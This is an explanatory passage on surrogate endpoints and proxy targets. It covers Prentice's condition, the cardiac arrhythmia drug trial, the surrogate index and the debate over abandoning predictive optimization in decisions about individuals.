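Some targets are good but arrive too late. A school cannot wait four years to learn whether tutoring raised its graduation rate, so it may use this year's grades as a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out when this is justified. If D is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome that matters, the central condition is

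P(Y | S, D) = P(Y | S)

Once we know the surrogate S, knowing the treatment must not help us predict the outcome Y any further. The treatment's whole effect on Y must therefore be reflected in S, which a strong correlation between S and Y does not guarantee.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard warning about proxy targets. People who have many irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. Doctors prescribed the drugs because they believed that suppressing the beats would save lives. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports the results for 1,498 patients who had responded to the drugs in an initial test and were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

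| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths over an average of 10 months | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia or cardiac arrest | 43 | 16 |

The drugs suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate. They evidently harmed the heart in a way that the count of extra beats did not capture, so Prentice's condition did not hold. The count could still have been useful for predicting who was in danger, but it was not a valid measure of whether treatment helped. Practice scores had the same problem in the Turkish experiment with GPT-4, where one version of the chatbot raised them but lowered exam scores.

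A treatment often works in several ways, so several surrogates may capture more of its effect than one. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine surrogates into an index, E[Y | S, X], which is the expected long-term outcome Y given the surrogates S and baseline characteristics X. They estimate the index from older data where the long-term outcome is known, then compare its average in the treated and untreated groups of a new experiment.

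Suppose 90 per cent of ninth graders in older data who passed all their courses later graduated, compared with 60 per cent of the others. If tutoring raises the share who pass everything from 50 to 70 per cent, the predicted graduation rate rises from 75 to 81 per cent, so the estimated effect on graduation is 6 percentage points. This estimate assumes that tutoring affects graduation only by helping students pass, and that the relationship between passing and graduating is the same as in the older data. If teachers marked the tutored students more generously, the predicted rate would rise without any more students graduating.

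Athey, Chetty and colleagues tested the index on a job training programme in California. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. This result supports using the same surrogates for similar programmes, but a new kind of programme could affect later employment in ways the early figures miss. Adding more surrogates may not prevent such errors. In the case of the heart drugs, an index of many heart measurements would also have failed unless one of them had registered the harm.

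### The case for abandoning some targets

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that some of these problems have no technical solution. They define "predictive optimization" systems as those that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. Examples include dropout warnings and forecasts of medical risk. The term excludes automated essay marking, which imitates past judgements instead of predicting an event.

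One of their seven objections is the mismatch between target and construct. They argue that an organisation's goals may be too vague or varied for a single variable to capture. Social scientists also use proxies, but mostly to study groups, where a mismatch matters less than in a decision about one person. Other objections are that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, that people can rarely contest a score, and that they may change their behaviour to influence it. A proposal to allocate donated kidneys by predicted years of life gained failed partly for this last reason, since patients whose kidneys failed earlier would have been more likely to get a transplant.

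Wang and colleagues examined eight widely used or especially consequential systems and found at least partial evidence for all seven objections in every case. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify them before use instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. The evidence is uneven, however, and for a life insurance tool it comes entirely from studies of similar systems or the researchers' own reasoning. Wang and colleagues also accept that the objections matter less when little is at stake, as with holiday advertisements.

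Instead of ranking people by a prediction, an institution can try to make the resource less scarce, choose by lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or give priority to broad categories of people. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US authorities used categories such as age and occupation. People could understand these rules, argue about them and work out when their turn would come. Authorities could also use the rules to reward health workers for the risks they had taken, which a ranking by predicted risk of death would not do.

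The strongest reply is that human decisions and simple rules rely on proxies too. Age was a proxy for the risk of dying of COVID-19, and eligibility for school lunches was a very crude proxy for need in Nevada. Liu and colleagues use "bureaucratic counterfactual" to mean what an organisation would do without a model. They cite a study of housing vouchers by Johnson and Zhang, who found that the priority categories reflected a loose mix of values, such as ideas about who deserves help and a preference for local people, rather than a stated goal for housing. A caseworker's impression of who is vulnerable is also a proxy, and it may vary between caseworkers.

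Wang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and note that organised interest groups can get their favoured categories into the rules. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. The disagreement is therefore largely about who has to compare the system with its alternatives, and with what evidence.

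The result of that comparison depends on the target. The cost algorithm's developers could greatly reduce its bias with data they already had, so its original label was a poor reason to abandon prediction. For student aid reminders, choosing recipients by lottery would have been better than choosing the students at highest risk. Forecasts after cardiac arrest are the hardest to repair, because no one knows how patients taken off life support would have fared if it had continued, and there is no way to verify an error rate. Without a forecast, doctors and families would still have to decide whether to continue life support, and they would still lack those outcomes.
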